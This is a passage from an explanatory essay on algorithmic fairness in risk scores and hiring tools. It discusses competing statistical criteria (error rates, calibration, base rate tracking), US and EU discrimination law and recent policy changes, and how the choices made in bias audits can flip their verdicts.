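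The conclusion also covers only the predictor, not how people use it. Hedden would usually address unjust effects without changing the predictor, for example through different thresholds, criminal justice reform or reparations. Where that is not feasible, Hedden thinks there is sometimes good reason to modify or abandon even a fair predictor.

### Error rates under a single standard

The predictor did worse in room B because the coins there were closer to 0.5. A decision-maker applies the same standard to two groups if the least risky people flagged, the marginal cases, are equally risky in both. Error rates also depend on everyone further from the threshold, so they can differ between groups held to the same standard. Researchers call this problem infra-marginality. Hedden traces the idea to Ian Ayres's 2002 work on policing and credits Corbett-Davies and Goel with bringing it into algorithmic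 fairness in 2018.

Suppose a court knows each defendant's true risk of reoffending and flags everyone above 50%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | 100 people at 10% risk | 100 people at 40% risk |
| Flagged | 100 people at 60% risk | 100 people at 90% risk |
| Base rate | 35% | 65% |
| FPR | 31% (40 of 130) | 14% (10 of 70) |
| FNR | 14% (10 of 70) | 31% (40 of 130) |
| PPV | 60% | 90% |

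Group A has more than twice the false positive rate of group B, although the court holds everyone to the same standard. A calibrated score with a single threshold often produces a higher false positive rate for the group with the higher base rate, as COMPAS did, but in this example group A has the lower base rate.

Predictive values have the same weakness. Researchers sometimes test police searches for bias by comparing how often officers find contraband in each group, on the assumption that a lower success rate means officers needed less suspicion to search. But the success rate also changes with the base rate, as the LessWrong post *appearing unfair in the wrong direction* points out. Someone using this test here would conclude from the PPVs of 60% and 90% that the court was harsher on group A. Infra-marginality therefore counts against Northpointe's comparison of PPVs as well as ProPublica's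 comparison of error rates, but not against calibration.

A defender of error rates can reply that the developer is partly responsible for the distribution of risk, because a risk estimate depends on what the developer knows about a person. Suppose better data would divide the 100 people at 60% in group A into 50 people at 90% and 50 at 30%. The court would then flag only the first 50, and the group's false positive rate would fall from 31% to 4%. Its false negative rate would rise from 14% to 36%, but total errors would fall from 50 to 30. The original and the new scores are both calibrated. If the court had collected detailed records on group B but not on group A, the original gap in false positive rates would reflect that neglect, and the use of a single threshold would not excuse it.

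### Would a wrongly flagged person prefer the other group?

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues directly against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness:

1. A higher false positive rate in their group gives people no reason to wish they belonged to the other group.
2. If they have no such reason, they cannot complain that the rate makes the procedure unfair to them.
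3. If nobody can make this complaint, the unequal rates are not enough to make the procedure unfair.

In the example, a teacher grades two sections of 30 students each. In section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B, and in section 2 the numbers are reversed. The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1, of which 2 are wrong, and 20 Bs in section 2, of which 4 are wrong. Among students who deserved an A, 10% in section 1 and 40% in section 2 received a B. Filbert, one of the four students wrongly given a B in section 2, complains that he was four times as likely to get the wrong grade as a student who deserved an A in section 1. Long answers that a B had a 20% chance of being wrong in either section, so Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in section 1.

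This answer is too quick, because only the Bs are equally reliable. Two of the 20 As in section 1 are wrong, compared with four of the 10 in section 2, so the grades violate sufficiency. The 20% also describes only students who have already received a B. Before grading, a student who knew only that their paper deserved an A would prefer to be in section 1.

The premise is more convincing if we imagine moving Filbert's actual paper to the other section. Suppose the teacher ignores sections, and the A papers in section 2 happen to be closer to the borderline. Filbert's paper would then get a B in either section. If the teacher instead marks section 2 down because its students have a poor reputation, Filbert has reason to prefer section 1. In both cases, the false positive rates could be 10% in section 1 and 40% in section 2, so Long is right that unequal rates alone cannot establish unfairness.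 When we imagine changing someone's race, it is harder to say what should stay fixed. Counterfactual fairness has the same difficulty.

Long also argues that requiring equal false positive rates leads to implausible recommendations. Suppose Broward County gave money, instead of jail, to everyone with a higher COMPAS score. Equalizing the false positive rates would require giving money to fewer Black defendants, or to white defendants at lower risk. Equalizing the share of future reoffenders who get the money, on the grounds that it is meant for them, would require an adjustment in the same direction, because 72% of Black reoffenders and 52% of white reoffenders would otherwise get it.

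Long suggests that equal false positive rates seem so clearly fair because we are thinking of cases without uncertainty. If 150 people are all fit for a caving trip and 30 must stay behind, a fair lottery gives men and women the same 20% chance of exclusion. A court cannot run such a lottery among harmless defendants because it doesn't know who they are.

In place of equal error rates, Long proposes thresholds that reflect how bad each error is. In the simplest version, correct decisions cost nothing, wrongly detaining someone costs *d*, and wrongly releasing someone costs *r*. Detention is then the better choice when the risk is above

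d / (d + r).

If wrongful release is three times as bad as wrongful detention, the threshold for detention is 25%. If detention does twice as much harm to members of one group, their threshold rises to 40%. Long sees many reasons to believe that pretrial detention is worse for Black defendants and their communities, which might justify a higher threshold for them. A high false positive rate can be one of those reasons, because jailing many harmless people from the same community may do more damage than the individual cases added together.

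This concession narrows the disagreement considerably. ProPublica's critics and defenders could both support detaining fewer Black defendants, but would still disagree about whether the unequal rate is itself the injustice or a sign of how much harm the errors do.

### The limits of calibration

The coin example doesn't count against calibration, but it does little to support it, since a score that equals the true chance cannot be miscalibrated. Hedden's argument for calibration is that without it, the same score would be evidence of different risks in different groups, which seems to amount to treating people differently because of their group.

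One difficulty for calibration is that everyone belongs to many groups. A COMPAS score, for example, means the same thing for Black and white defendants but not for women and men. Calibration by race therefore doesn't guarantee that a score means the same thing for any two individuals. Only a perfect predictor could be calibrated within every group, because the people who will reoffend are one such group. A defender of calibration needs a further reason for choosing some groups over others, and that reason will probably concern the groups' history or social position, which the coin example leaves out.

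Calibration also permits crude discrimination. *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which two of three Asian defendants and one of three Hispanic defendants reoffend. Every Asian defendant is scored 2/3 and every Hispanic defendant 1/3. These scores are perfectly calibrated, but a threshold of one half flags all the Asian defendants and none of the Hispanic ones, purely because of their ethnicity.

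Hedden and Long accept that calibration is not sufficient for fairness. Hedden suggests that fairness may also require ignoring group membership, but that requirement can conflict with calibration too. If the coins have no labels, and we know only that every coin in room A has a 10% chance of heads and every coin in room B a 30% chance, we can calibrate the scores only by basing them on the room. Hedden would then be inclined to give up the rule against using group membership.

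Others doubt that calibration is always necessary. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement*, describe one case in which unequal calibration is unfair and another in which it is not, depending on how the quality of the scores affects people's interests. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018) argues that, because ordinary training often produces calibration by itself, we should be satisfied with calibration as a fairness criterion only where we would be comfortable using machine learning with no fairness constraint.

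### Belief and action

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that predictive value is the wrong kind of measure because it bears on what we should believe about a person, whereas fairness usually concerns how we treat them. How we should treat someone also depends on the consequences of being wrong.

Two of the article's examples separate belief from action. In one, a doctor thinks a baby is very unlikely to have rabies but recommends shots after the family finds a bat in the house, because the disease is fatal without prompt treatment. In the other, a juror is 75% confident that John punched Bill. The juror should find John liable if Bill is suing him, but acquit him if he is charged with a crime, because convicting an innocent person is much worse than letting a guilty one go.

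Hellman therefore proposes comparing the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate between groups, a measure she calls error ratio parity. Suppose courts convicted white defendants only on proof beyond reasonable doubt, but Black defendants whenever guilt was more likely than not. This would plainly be unequal treatment, and it would change the balance between wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals for each group. A difference in that balance might therefore indicate that the groups were held to different standards. For COMPAS, the ratio was 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants.

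Hellman concedes that infra-marginality is a serious problem for this inference. In the court example above, the ratios are about 2.2 and 0.5 even though the standard is the same. The ratio should match for people who face the same evidence, but a confusion matrix combines people who face strong evidence with people who face hardly any.

Hellman still treats unequal ratios between a historically mistreated group and others as evidence of possible unfairness. They are a reason to spend money checking the data, since police may have arrested one group more readily, and to ask whether the system compounds an earlier injustice. If Black defendants left school early because their schools were bad, and leaving school early predicts reoffending, a score that uses education disadvantages them again for having had bad schools, even if the data are accurate.

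These are good reasons for caution, but they rest mostly on the difference in base rates and the history behind it. Equal ratios would not show that the data were sound or that no injustice was being compounded, so an auditor should still investigate the data and the history.

Belief and action are also harder to separate than the argument requires. Long imagines that a score of 8 means an 80% risk for white defendants but a 60% risk for Black defendants, and that a judge, unaware of this, detains everyone who scores 8 or more. At that score, a white defendant has a 20% chance of being detained needlessly and a Black defendant a 40% chance, so the judge's mistaken belief leads to unequal treatment. Predictive value may not determine where a judge should set the threshold, but a judge who uses a common threshold needs scores that mean the same thing for both groups.

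Hellman also disagrees with the legal scholar Aziz Huq about whose interests count. Huq would weigh all the harms and benefits to a racial minority, including the benefit to potential crime victims. Hellman compares only the people the algorithm scores. Suppose an exam wrongly gave low grades to well-prepared men. Unprepared men who never took it might face less competition for jobs, but this would not make the exam fair to the men who took it.

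### Tracking the base rates

The philosopher Benjamin Eva introduced another criterion in 2022, base rate tracking. Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, states it as a requirement that the difference between two groups' average scores equal the difference between their base rates:

average score in a − average score in b = p_a − p_b.

The idea is that an algorithm should treat groups differently only to the extent that they differ. It resembles individual fairness, but it compares groups by their base rates, so nobody has to decide how similar two people are. Eva argues that leaving that decision to another algorithm would only raise the question of whether that algorithm is fair.

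If we count ProPublica's labels as scores of 0 and 1, COMPAS fails this test, because the shares flagged differ by about twice as much as the base rates. At the stricter cut-off between 7 and 8, the shares differ by about 16 points, closer to the 12-point difference in base rates. *Reevaluating COMPAS* measures the departure from base rate tracking in four ways and finds significant deviations.

The coin predictor satisfies base rate tracking, since the average score is 0.5 in both rooms, so Hedden's example does not rule it out as a requirement of fairness. Stewart and colleagues prove that calibration within groups implies base rate tracking, but not vice versa. In their example, raising every Asian defendant's score from 2/3 to 5/6 and every Hispanic defendant's from 1/3 to 1/2 breaks calibration but leaves the difference between the group averages at 1/3.

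Stewart and colleagues prove that base rate tracking, a criterion weaker than calibration, also conflicts with equal error rates. Kleinberg and colleagues' proof uses calibration only to show that the groups' average scores differ by p_a − p_b, which base rate tracking requires by definition. The rest of the proof is unchanged, so when base rates differ, only a perfect predictor can satisfy both base rate tracking and equal error rates.

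Eva leaves open whether to compare differences or ratios. With ratios, each group's average score divided by its base rate must be the same. For yes-or-no decisions, this is the measure Miconi added to the conflict. When base rates differ, equal ratios are compatible with equal error rates only if everyone without the outcome scores zero. Stewart and colleagues state that only a perfect predictor can satisfy both, but a score of 0.5 for every reoffender and 0 for everyone else also does. No realistic risk score comes close to this, so switching to ratios does not resolve the conflict in practice.

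Base rate tracking is also weak on its own. A county could satisfy it exactly by flagging 51.4% of Black defendants and 39.4% of white defendants by lottery, so it is at most one requirement among several. Any error in the recorded base rates also carries over to it. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, weaken calibration in a different way. Their criterion, Spanning, can hold alongside equal error rates in realistic cases, but they do not consider it sufficient for fairness.

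### Looking beyond the formula

Some critics think it is a mistake to search for the right criterion. In *Affirmative Algorithms*, Zhang (2022) argues that most prominent criteria equalize some form of accuracy and often miss the point of equality. Zhang turns instead to relational equality, a philosophical view concerned with whether people relate to one another as equals.

Ben Green, a researcher who has worked as a data scientist for American cities, published a book-length alternative, *Algorithmic Realism*, in October 2026. *Pour un réalisme algorithmique* (Guillaud, 2026) describes the book's target as "algorithmic formalism", a method that examines an algorithm's mathematical properties but not its social setting. Under this method, a formal guarantee covers the algorithm's technical behavior but not its effects in use. Green wants data scientists to start from the social problem and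 respond to inequality with structural changes instead of fairness measures.

Green's work in Boston illustrates the method. The emergency services wanted ambulances to arrive faster. The data showed that many trips were for people who needed social services more than urgent medical care, and that these calls clustered in certain neighborhoods in the late afternoon and early evening. The city created a dedicated team for these calls, which gave people better help and freed ambulances for medical emergencies. A more sophisticated model of where to station ambulances would not have produced this solution. In Broward County, the same approach would begin with why people are in jail before trial and what else the county could offer them.

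Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, goes further. Narayanan co-wrote the textbook that sorts the criteria into independence, separation and sufficiency, and describes the work as an "exercise in disillusionment". The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Justice depends on how a whole system of decisions treats people, including its officials, procedures and appeals.
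2. Statistical fairness criteria describe only the algorithm.
3. The algorithm's statistics have only a loose connection to what happens to people.

Asking whether an algorithm is fair by such criteria is a category error, because fairness is a property of the whole system and the algorithm is only one part of it.

Evidence for the third premise comes from Kentucky, where a risk assessment for bail benefited white defendants more than Black defendants. Judges in mostly white rural counties responded to the tool by releasing more people than judges in racially mixed urban counties did. The disparity came from this difference in judges' responses, not from more biased predictions, so an audit of the scores could not have found it.

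Narayanan also asks whether COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. Jailing people for crimes they have not yet committed may be wrong whoever they are. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked survey respondents to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. The answers implied that even a short time in jail is a grave harm, and Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify detention. If they are right, the proper threshold for detention may be so high that no defendant reaches it, and equalizing errors at a lower threshold would not make detention just.

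Narayanan considers how much disparity to tolerate a question for democratic politics. In 2016, white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in neighborhoods where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had chosen the areas for cost and efficiency. People with almost any view of what Amazon owed the excluded neighborhoods can find a fairness definition that supports it, so choosing a definition only restates their disagreement.

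Much of this is persuasive, but "category error" overstates it. Narayanan accepts that error rates can be useful for diagnosis, as long as nobody treats them as constraints to satisfy. He lists a few cases in which finding a disparity led to change, such as Amazon abandoning a gender-biased résumé screener. The health-care algorithm that predicted cost instead of need is perhaps a better example, because its statistics exposed a flaw that affected who got care.

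Studying the whole system does not avoid the choice between definitions either, because the impossibility theorems also apply to human decisions. After Kentucky's reform, release rates rose more for white defendants than for Black defendants across the state, but rose by similar amounts for both groups within the same county. The statewide comparison is a form of demographic parity, and the comparison within counties is a form of conditional parity. A legislature judging whether the reform was fair would still have to decide which comparison mattered.

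## Which definitions does the law apply?

American discrimination law is older than most of the statistical definitions and does not adopt any of them outright. It recognizes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means deciding about someone because of a protected attribute, such as rejecting an applicant because she is a woman. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that excludes one group more than another when the practice is not necessary enough to justify this effect. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment, prohibits both.

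### Treatment and impact

The Supreme Court recognized disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required workers to have a high school education or pass a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job well, and both excluded Black workers disproportionately. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled for the workers anyway. Since Congress amended Title VII in 1991, a case has had three steps, which the Justice Department describes in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026):

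1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

The first step usually compares selection rates, so it resembles a check for demographic parity. But unequal rates only require the employer to justify the practice. The employer can do so by showing that a test predicts job performance, which is a question about accuracy. No step requires equal false positive rates or equal predictive values.

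The ban on disparate treatment is closer to fairness through unawareness, though it also covers an employer who deliberately uses a proxy. Legal Theory Blog's *Eboigbe on Code, Data, and Design in Algorithmic Discrimination* (2026) summarizes a paper in which Edwin Eboigbe matches legal theories to the causes of a biased output. In his scheme, disparate treatment covers a discriminatory rule that someone wrote into the code, and disparate impact covers a pattern that a model learned from skewed data. Untested design choices, such as which outcome to predict, fall under a less developed theory, which holds that developers have a duty to investigate.

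Title VII does not cover decisions about jailing people. A defendant could challenge COMPAS under the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, but the Supreme Court held in 1976 that a law does not violate this guarantee merely because it affects one race more than another. The defendant would have to prove a discriminatory purpose. The gap in error rates that ProPublica found would not be enough by itself, especially since COMPAS does not use race as an input.

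### Repairs that may break the law

Setting a different threshold for each group can reduce disparate impact, but it is itself disparate treatment. The equalized-odds adjustment for COMPAS, for example, would flag some white defendants partly because of their race. A court would allow a government to do this only if the racial rule was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few such rules pass that test. In 1991, Congress explicitly barred employers from adjusting employment test scores or using different cut-offs on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin.

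Employers can face this problem without any algorithm. New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters a promotion exam, and white candidates did better than others. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" to believe it would lose such a suit.

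A repair that applies the same rule to everyone is legally safer. One example is the new label that Obermeyer and colleagues tried in health care, which selected more Black patients without any fairness constraint. The third step of a Title VII case gives employers a reason to look for alternatives like this. However, the Office of Legal Counsel considers even a race-neutral change intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, reweighting training data by race would be risky, even if the finished model never used race. A developer who changes the label would do well to record that the new one better measures what the model is meant to predict.

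### The four-fifths rule

The best-known numerical test in this area is the four-fifths rule, from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. The rule uses the impact ratio, which is one group's rate of favorable decisions divided by the highest rate of any group. Agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, the Guidelines' term for disparate impact. An employer that hires 50% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants has a ratio of 0.7 and so fails the test.

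The rule belongs to employment and has no legal force for a criminal risk score, but COMPAS can illustrate the arithmetic. If a low score is the favorable decision,

- Black defendants: (990 + 532) / 3,696 = 41.2%;
- white defendants: (1,139 + 461) / 2,454 = 65.2%;
- impact ratio: 41.2 / 65.2 = 0.63.

COMPAS would fail by a wide margin. Even a score that predicted every outcome correctly would barely have passed, because it would have rated 48.6% of Black defendants and 60.6% of white defendants low risk, a ratio of just over 0.80.

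The result also depends on the threshold. At the stricter cut-off that Flores and colleagues tried, about 73% of Black defendants and 89% of white defendants avoid the high-risk label. The ratio of these rates is 0.82, which passes the four-fifths rule, although Black defendants are about two and a half times as likely to be rated high risk. When most people in both groups receive the favorable decision, the ratio stays close to 1 even if one group is far more likely to receive the unfavorable one.

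The Guidelines treat four-fifths as a rule of thumb. A smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on only a few people. For example, hiring five of ten men and three of ten women gives a ratio of 0.6, but the difference could easily be due to chance. An employer who fails the test can still justify the practice, and passing doesn't guarantee a win in court.

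### Federal policy since April 2025

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (White House, 2025), that aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order states that the threat of liability all but requires businesses to engage in racial balancing. It tells agencies to make enforcement a low priority and review their pending cases, and directs the Attorney General to begin removing disparate impact from the regulations under Title VI, which covers programs that receive federal money. Agencies have since acted in several areas.

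- **Employment.** The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, told its investigators in September 2025 to close all pending disparate-impact charges, according to the law firm Dorsey (2025). In June 2026 it voted to withdraw its guidance on voluntary affirmative action, as described in National Law Review's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidance for Employers* (2026).
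- **Federally funded programs.** The Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate-impact liability from its Title VI regulations on December 10, 2025. The Department of Transportation followed in June 2026, according to HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026).
- **Credit.** In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a final rule ending its use of disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026).
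- **Housing.** The housing department proposed in January 2026 to eliminate its disparate-impact regulations, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*.

The EEOC also plans to rescind its interpretive parts of the Uniform Guidelines, which would remove its endorsement of the four-fifths rule. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the plan went to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the agency's timetable projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, that would let other agencies keep their own interpretations. The federal government's personnel office, OPM, has already removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations.

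None of this repeals Title VII. Workers and state and local agencies can still sue, and the four-fifths rule remains relevant to such cases, according to Hinshaw & Culbertson's *Presidential Executive Order Seeks to Eliminate Disparate Impact Liability*. The change matters more under Title VI. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals could not enforce disparate-impact regulations under that law, so when an agency removes its regulations, nobody can enforce them in its place. Title VI also fits risk scores like COMPAS better than Title VII does, since many criminal justice agencies receive federal money.

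### The argument over business necessity

The Justice Department went further on June 9, 2026, when its Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's approach to disparate impact was unconstitutional. The office argues that nearly every qualification or hiring process affects some group disproportionately, so employers who fear liability will hire to meet racial targets. It would keep disparate impact only as a way to detect intentional discrimination. Under its approach, an employer would only have to show that a practice was a rational way to serve a valid purpose, and tests and background checks would count as job-related by default. The worker would have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative existed.

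The Office's starting point has some support, since even a perfect predictor violates demographic parity when base rates differ. But an employer with an accurate tool can already defend it at the second step, so the Office's reading would mainly help employers whose tools predict poorly. A model trained on biased callbacks, like those in Sariola and colleagues' résumé data, looks job-related because it imitates real hiring decisions, and only a study of how people perform at work would show whether it is. The Office objects that the Guidelines make these studies too burdensome, with 19 to 34 "essential" documentation requirements, depending on the type of study. That would be a better reason to simplify the studies than to presume that a test is valid.

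Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, defends the older reading for this reason. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), she argues that the test of any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires, and that AI tools can reject qualified people for reasons even the employer cannot explain. A group of former officials also criticized the Office's legal argument, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*. They say the Supreme Court has long treated the bans on disparate treatment and disparate impact as compatible, and that the Office relies heavily on a concurrence in *Ricci* that no other justice joined.

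The Office has newer support in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court limited part of the Voting Rights Act to cases where circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The Office wants the same limit for Title VII. *Ricci* left the constitutional question open. Until a court answers it, employers can still be liable because the Office's opinion does not have the force of law, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out.

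### Colorado's retreat

Some state discrimination laws still allow disparate-impact claims, although the executive order directed the Attorney General to look for grounds to override those laws. New York City requires hiring tools to undergo audits that report impact ratios. Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have gone further by requiring companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to assess their systems every year.

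That law never took effect. On May 14, 2026, the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers. It requires transparency and documentation, and gives consumers certain rights. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

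Neither version will be in force at the end of 2026. Companies will still be liable for discrimination under other laws, and Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that developers and users of these systems cannot shift that liability to each other by contract.

### Facebook job advertisements in Europe

EU law makes a similar distinction. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favorably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected attribute. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule or practice puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule or practice has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. The necessity requirement is stricter than the rational purpose that the Office of Legal Counsel would accept. The EU's equality directives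 set no numerical threshold like the four-fifths rule.

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, in February 2025, and France's equalities regulator, in October 2025, applied these ideas to the algorithm Facebook uses to deliver job advertisements and found the delivery discriminatory. Both acted after an investigation by the campaign group Global Witness, according to *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026). The test advertisements did not target either sex, but in France, Facebook showed the ones for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time and the ones for mechanics to women 6% of the time.

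Meta, which owns Facebook, rejected the French ruling, arguing that its algorithms look for the people most interested in an advertisement, much as a sports brand advertises in a sports magazine rather than a gardening one. This argument resembles separation, with interest as the outcome, which allows an audience to be mostly one sex. The Global Witness figures don't account for interest, so they are closer to a measure of independence.

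Meta's defense would be stronger if Meta had a measure of interest that didn't rely on past behavior. A platform infers interest largely from that behavior, which depends partly on the jobs people have already seen and been offered. Independence is also easier to justify for job advertisements than for most predictions, because people can't apply for a job they never hear about. Even so, a 93% share isn't enough to determine how much of the gap Facebook's algorithm created and how much reflected real differences in what users wanted.

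### The EU AI Act and its missing metric

The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply before anyone complains. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and testing data for possible bias and to take steps to detect, prevent and mitigate it. High-risk systems include those used in employment, credit, education and welfare. The article does not specify a fairness metric, and *Standardised bias?* explains that the EU left much of the technical detail to its standards bodies.

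Those bodies are drafting a standard on bias, prEN 18283, which they opened for public comment in October 2026. The draft acknowledges that a system cannot optimize every bias metric at once. According to Napolitano, it requires a provider to

1. identify the groups at risk, starting with the categories in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights;
2. choose a metric for each risk and justify the choice;
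3. set the acceptable margin of error before testing;
4. record all of this in a "bias profile" in the system's technical documentation.

The draft requires providers to test the data and the system's outputs, but only recommends that they test real-world outcomes. A provider that skips the outcome tests could miss harm like that in Facebook's system, where the problem was who actually saw the advertisements.

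None of these duties apply yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed its high-risk duties. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in areas such as employment and credit, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).

#### Should the law name a metric?

Napolitano uses a hiring example that shows why lawmakers might hesitate. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and 50 in the first group and 20 in the second are qualified. A tool that recommends 80% of the qualified people and 10% of the unqualified people in each group satisfies equalized odds. It recommends 45 people from the first group and 24 from the second. The recommendations are right 89% of the time for the first group and 67% for the second, and the impact ratio is only 0.53. If the law required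 demographic parity instead, the tool might recommend 30 people from each group. At best, it would then find all 20 qualified people in the second group but only 30 of the 50 in the first.

Which result is better depends on why the qualification rates differ, whether the records of qualification are accurate, and what happens to people the tool rejects. A legislature cannot know these things for every system in advance. A metric suited to hiring could do harm in medical screening, where flagging groups at equal rates might mean missing disease in the group that has more of it. Requiring providers to set their tolerance before testing also guards against running several tests and reporting whichever the system passes.

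A provider can still choose an easy metric in advance. If Northpointe had chosen equal PPV with a tolerance of 5 percentage points, COMPAS would have passed on the original data despite its unequal false positive rates. A developer can also move disparities from a metric it reports to one it leaves out. The draft's scope does little to prevent either practice. *Artificial Intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, states that the scope includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification".

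Napolitano's main complaint is that affected people cannot see which fairness objective a provider chose or what disparity it considers acceptable. Only the provider and the authorities see the bias profile, and people have no right to know either fact in advance. Most high-risk systems in employment, credit, education and welfare need no external audit before use, so the company that builds the system also judges whether it complies. The Facebook rulings happened only because an outside group investigated, and the EU's highest court ruled on the German credit scorer SCHUFA only because someone who had been refused credit challenged the decision.

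These serious objections are mostly about secrecy and self-assessment, which naming a metric in the law would not fix. Requiring providers to publish their chosen metric and the full confusion matrix for each group seems a better remedy, because outsiders could then calculate other metrics. Equality bodies and courts could also use the figures in indirect discrimination cases, which a company can still face even if it meets the AI Act's standard.

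## What can a bias audit establish when the definitions disagree?

A bias audit, often done by an outside party, tests a system's outputs for differences between groups. A book reviewed in Guillaud's *Auditer l'IA* (2026) defines an AI audit more broadly, as a rigorous and systematic evaluation of a system against stated claims, expectations or standards. When the standards conflict, honest auditors can reach opposite verdicts on the same system.

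Two auditors can reach opposite verdicts on the original COMPAS counts without either making a mistake. Suppose they agree to pass the score if the gap between Black and white defendants is at most 5 percentage points. The first wants judges to be able to rely on the score, so she compares positive predictive values (63.0% and 59.1%) and passes it, while the second wants to protect people who will not reoffend, so he compares false positive rates (44.8% and 23.5%) and fails it.

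### Six choices behind a verdict

The fairness criterion is only one of the choices an auditor makes. The auditor who gave COMPAS a passing result found a gap of about 4 points, but changing any one of six choices would have reversed that result.

| Choice | Her audit | Alternative | Gap under the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion | PPV | FPR | 21 points |
| Groups | Black and white defendants | Women and men | 14 points |
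| Threshold | Between 4 and 5 | Low enough to flag everyone | 12 points |
| Outcome variable | Any new arrest | New arrest for a violent offense | 9 points |
| Comparison data | ProPublica's original file | The corrected file | 6 points |
| Tolerance | 5 points | 3 points | 4 points, now too large |

The figures for violent offenses and for sex cover only people in the high band, with scores of 8 to 10. The racial gap for any new arrest in that band was just 2 points, so the stricter cut-off does not explain the failures.

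An organization that arranges its own audit could make these choices after seeing the results. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) tested how much evaluation choices alone can change a fairness score, keeping the model and the criterion fixed. Their models predicted which low-income Americans had public health insurance, and the score measured departures from equalized odds by race. They varied whether to merge all minority groups into one, whether to leave some groups out, and which of seven sets of people to test on. The same model's score differed widely among the 28 possible combinations.

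Merging groups can hide a disparity completely. If two equally large minority groups have false positive rates of 10% and 30%, their combined rate is 20%, the same as that of a majority group with a 20% rate. Simson and colleagues call the deliberate use of such choices "fairness hacking". They propose publishing the results for every reasonable combination of choices, so that readers can see whether the favorable result is typical.

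### New York City's impact ratios

A legislature can also limit these choices by setting the criterion itself. New York City did this in Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023 and covers automated tools for hiring and promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. According to its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), an employer may not use such a tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received notice.

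The *Bias Audit* section of the Rules of the City of New York sets out two calculations. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates impact ratios from the groups' selection rates. In the city's example, a tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%) and 412 of 797 white applicants (52%), so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and compares the share of each group that scores above it. The auditor repeats each calculation by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

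Both calculations measure independence, because they use only people's groups and the tool's outputs, not errors or job performance. Selective labels would make error rates hard to calculate anyway. Under federal employment law, if selection rates differ, the next question is whether the test is related to the job. The city's audit doesn't examine this.

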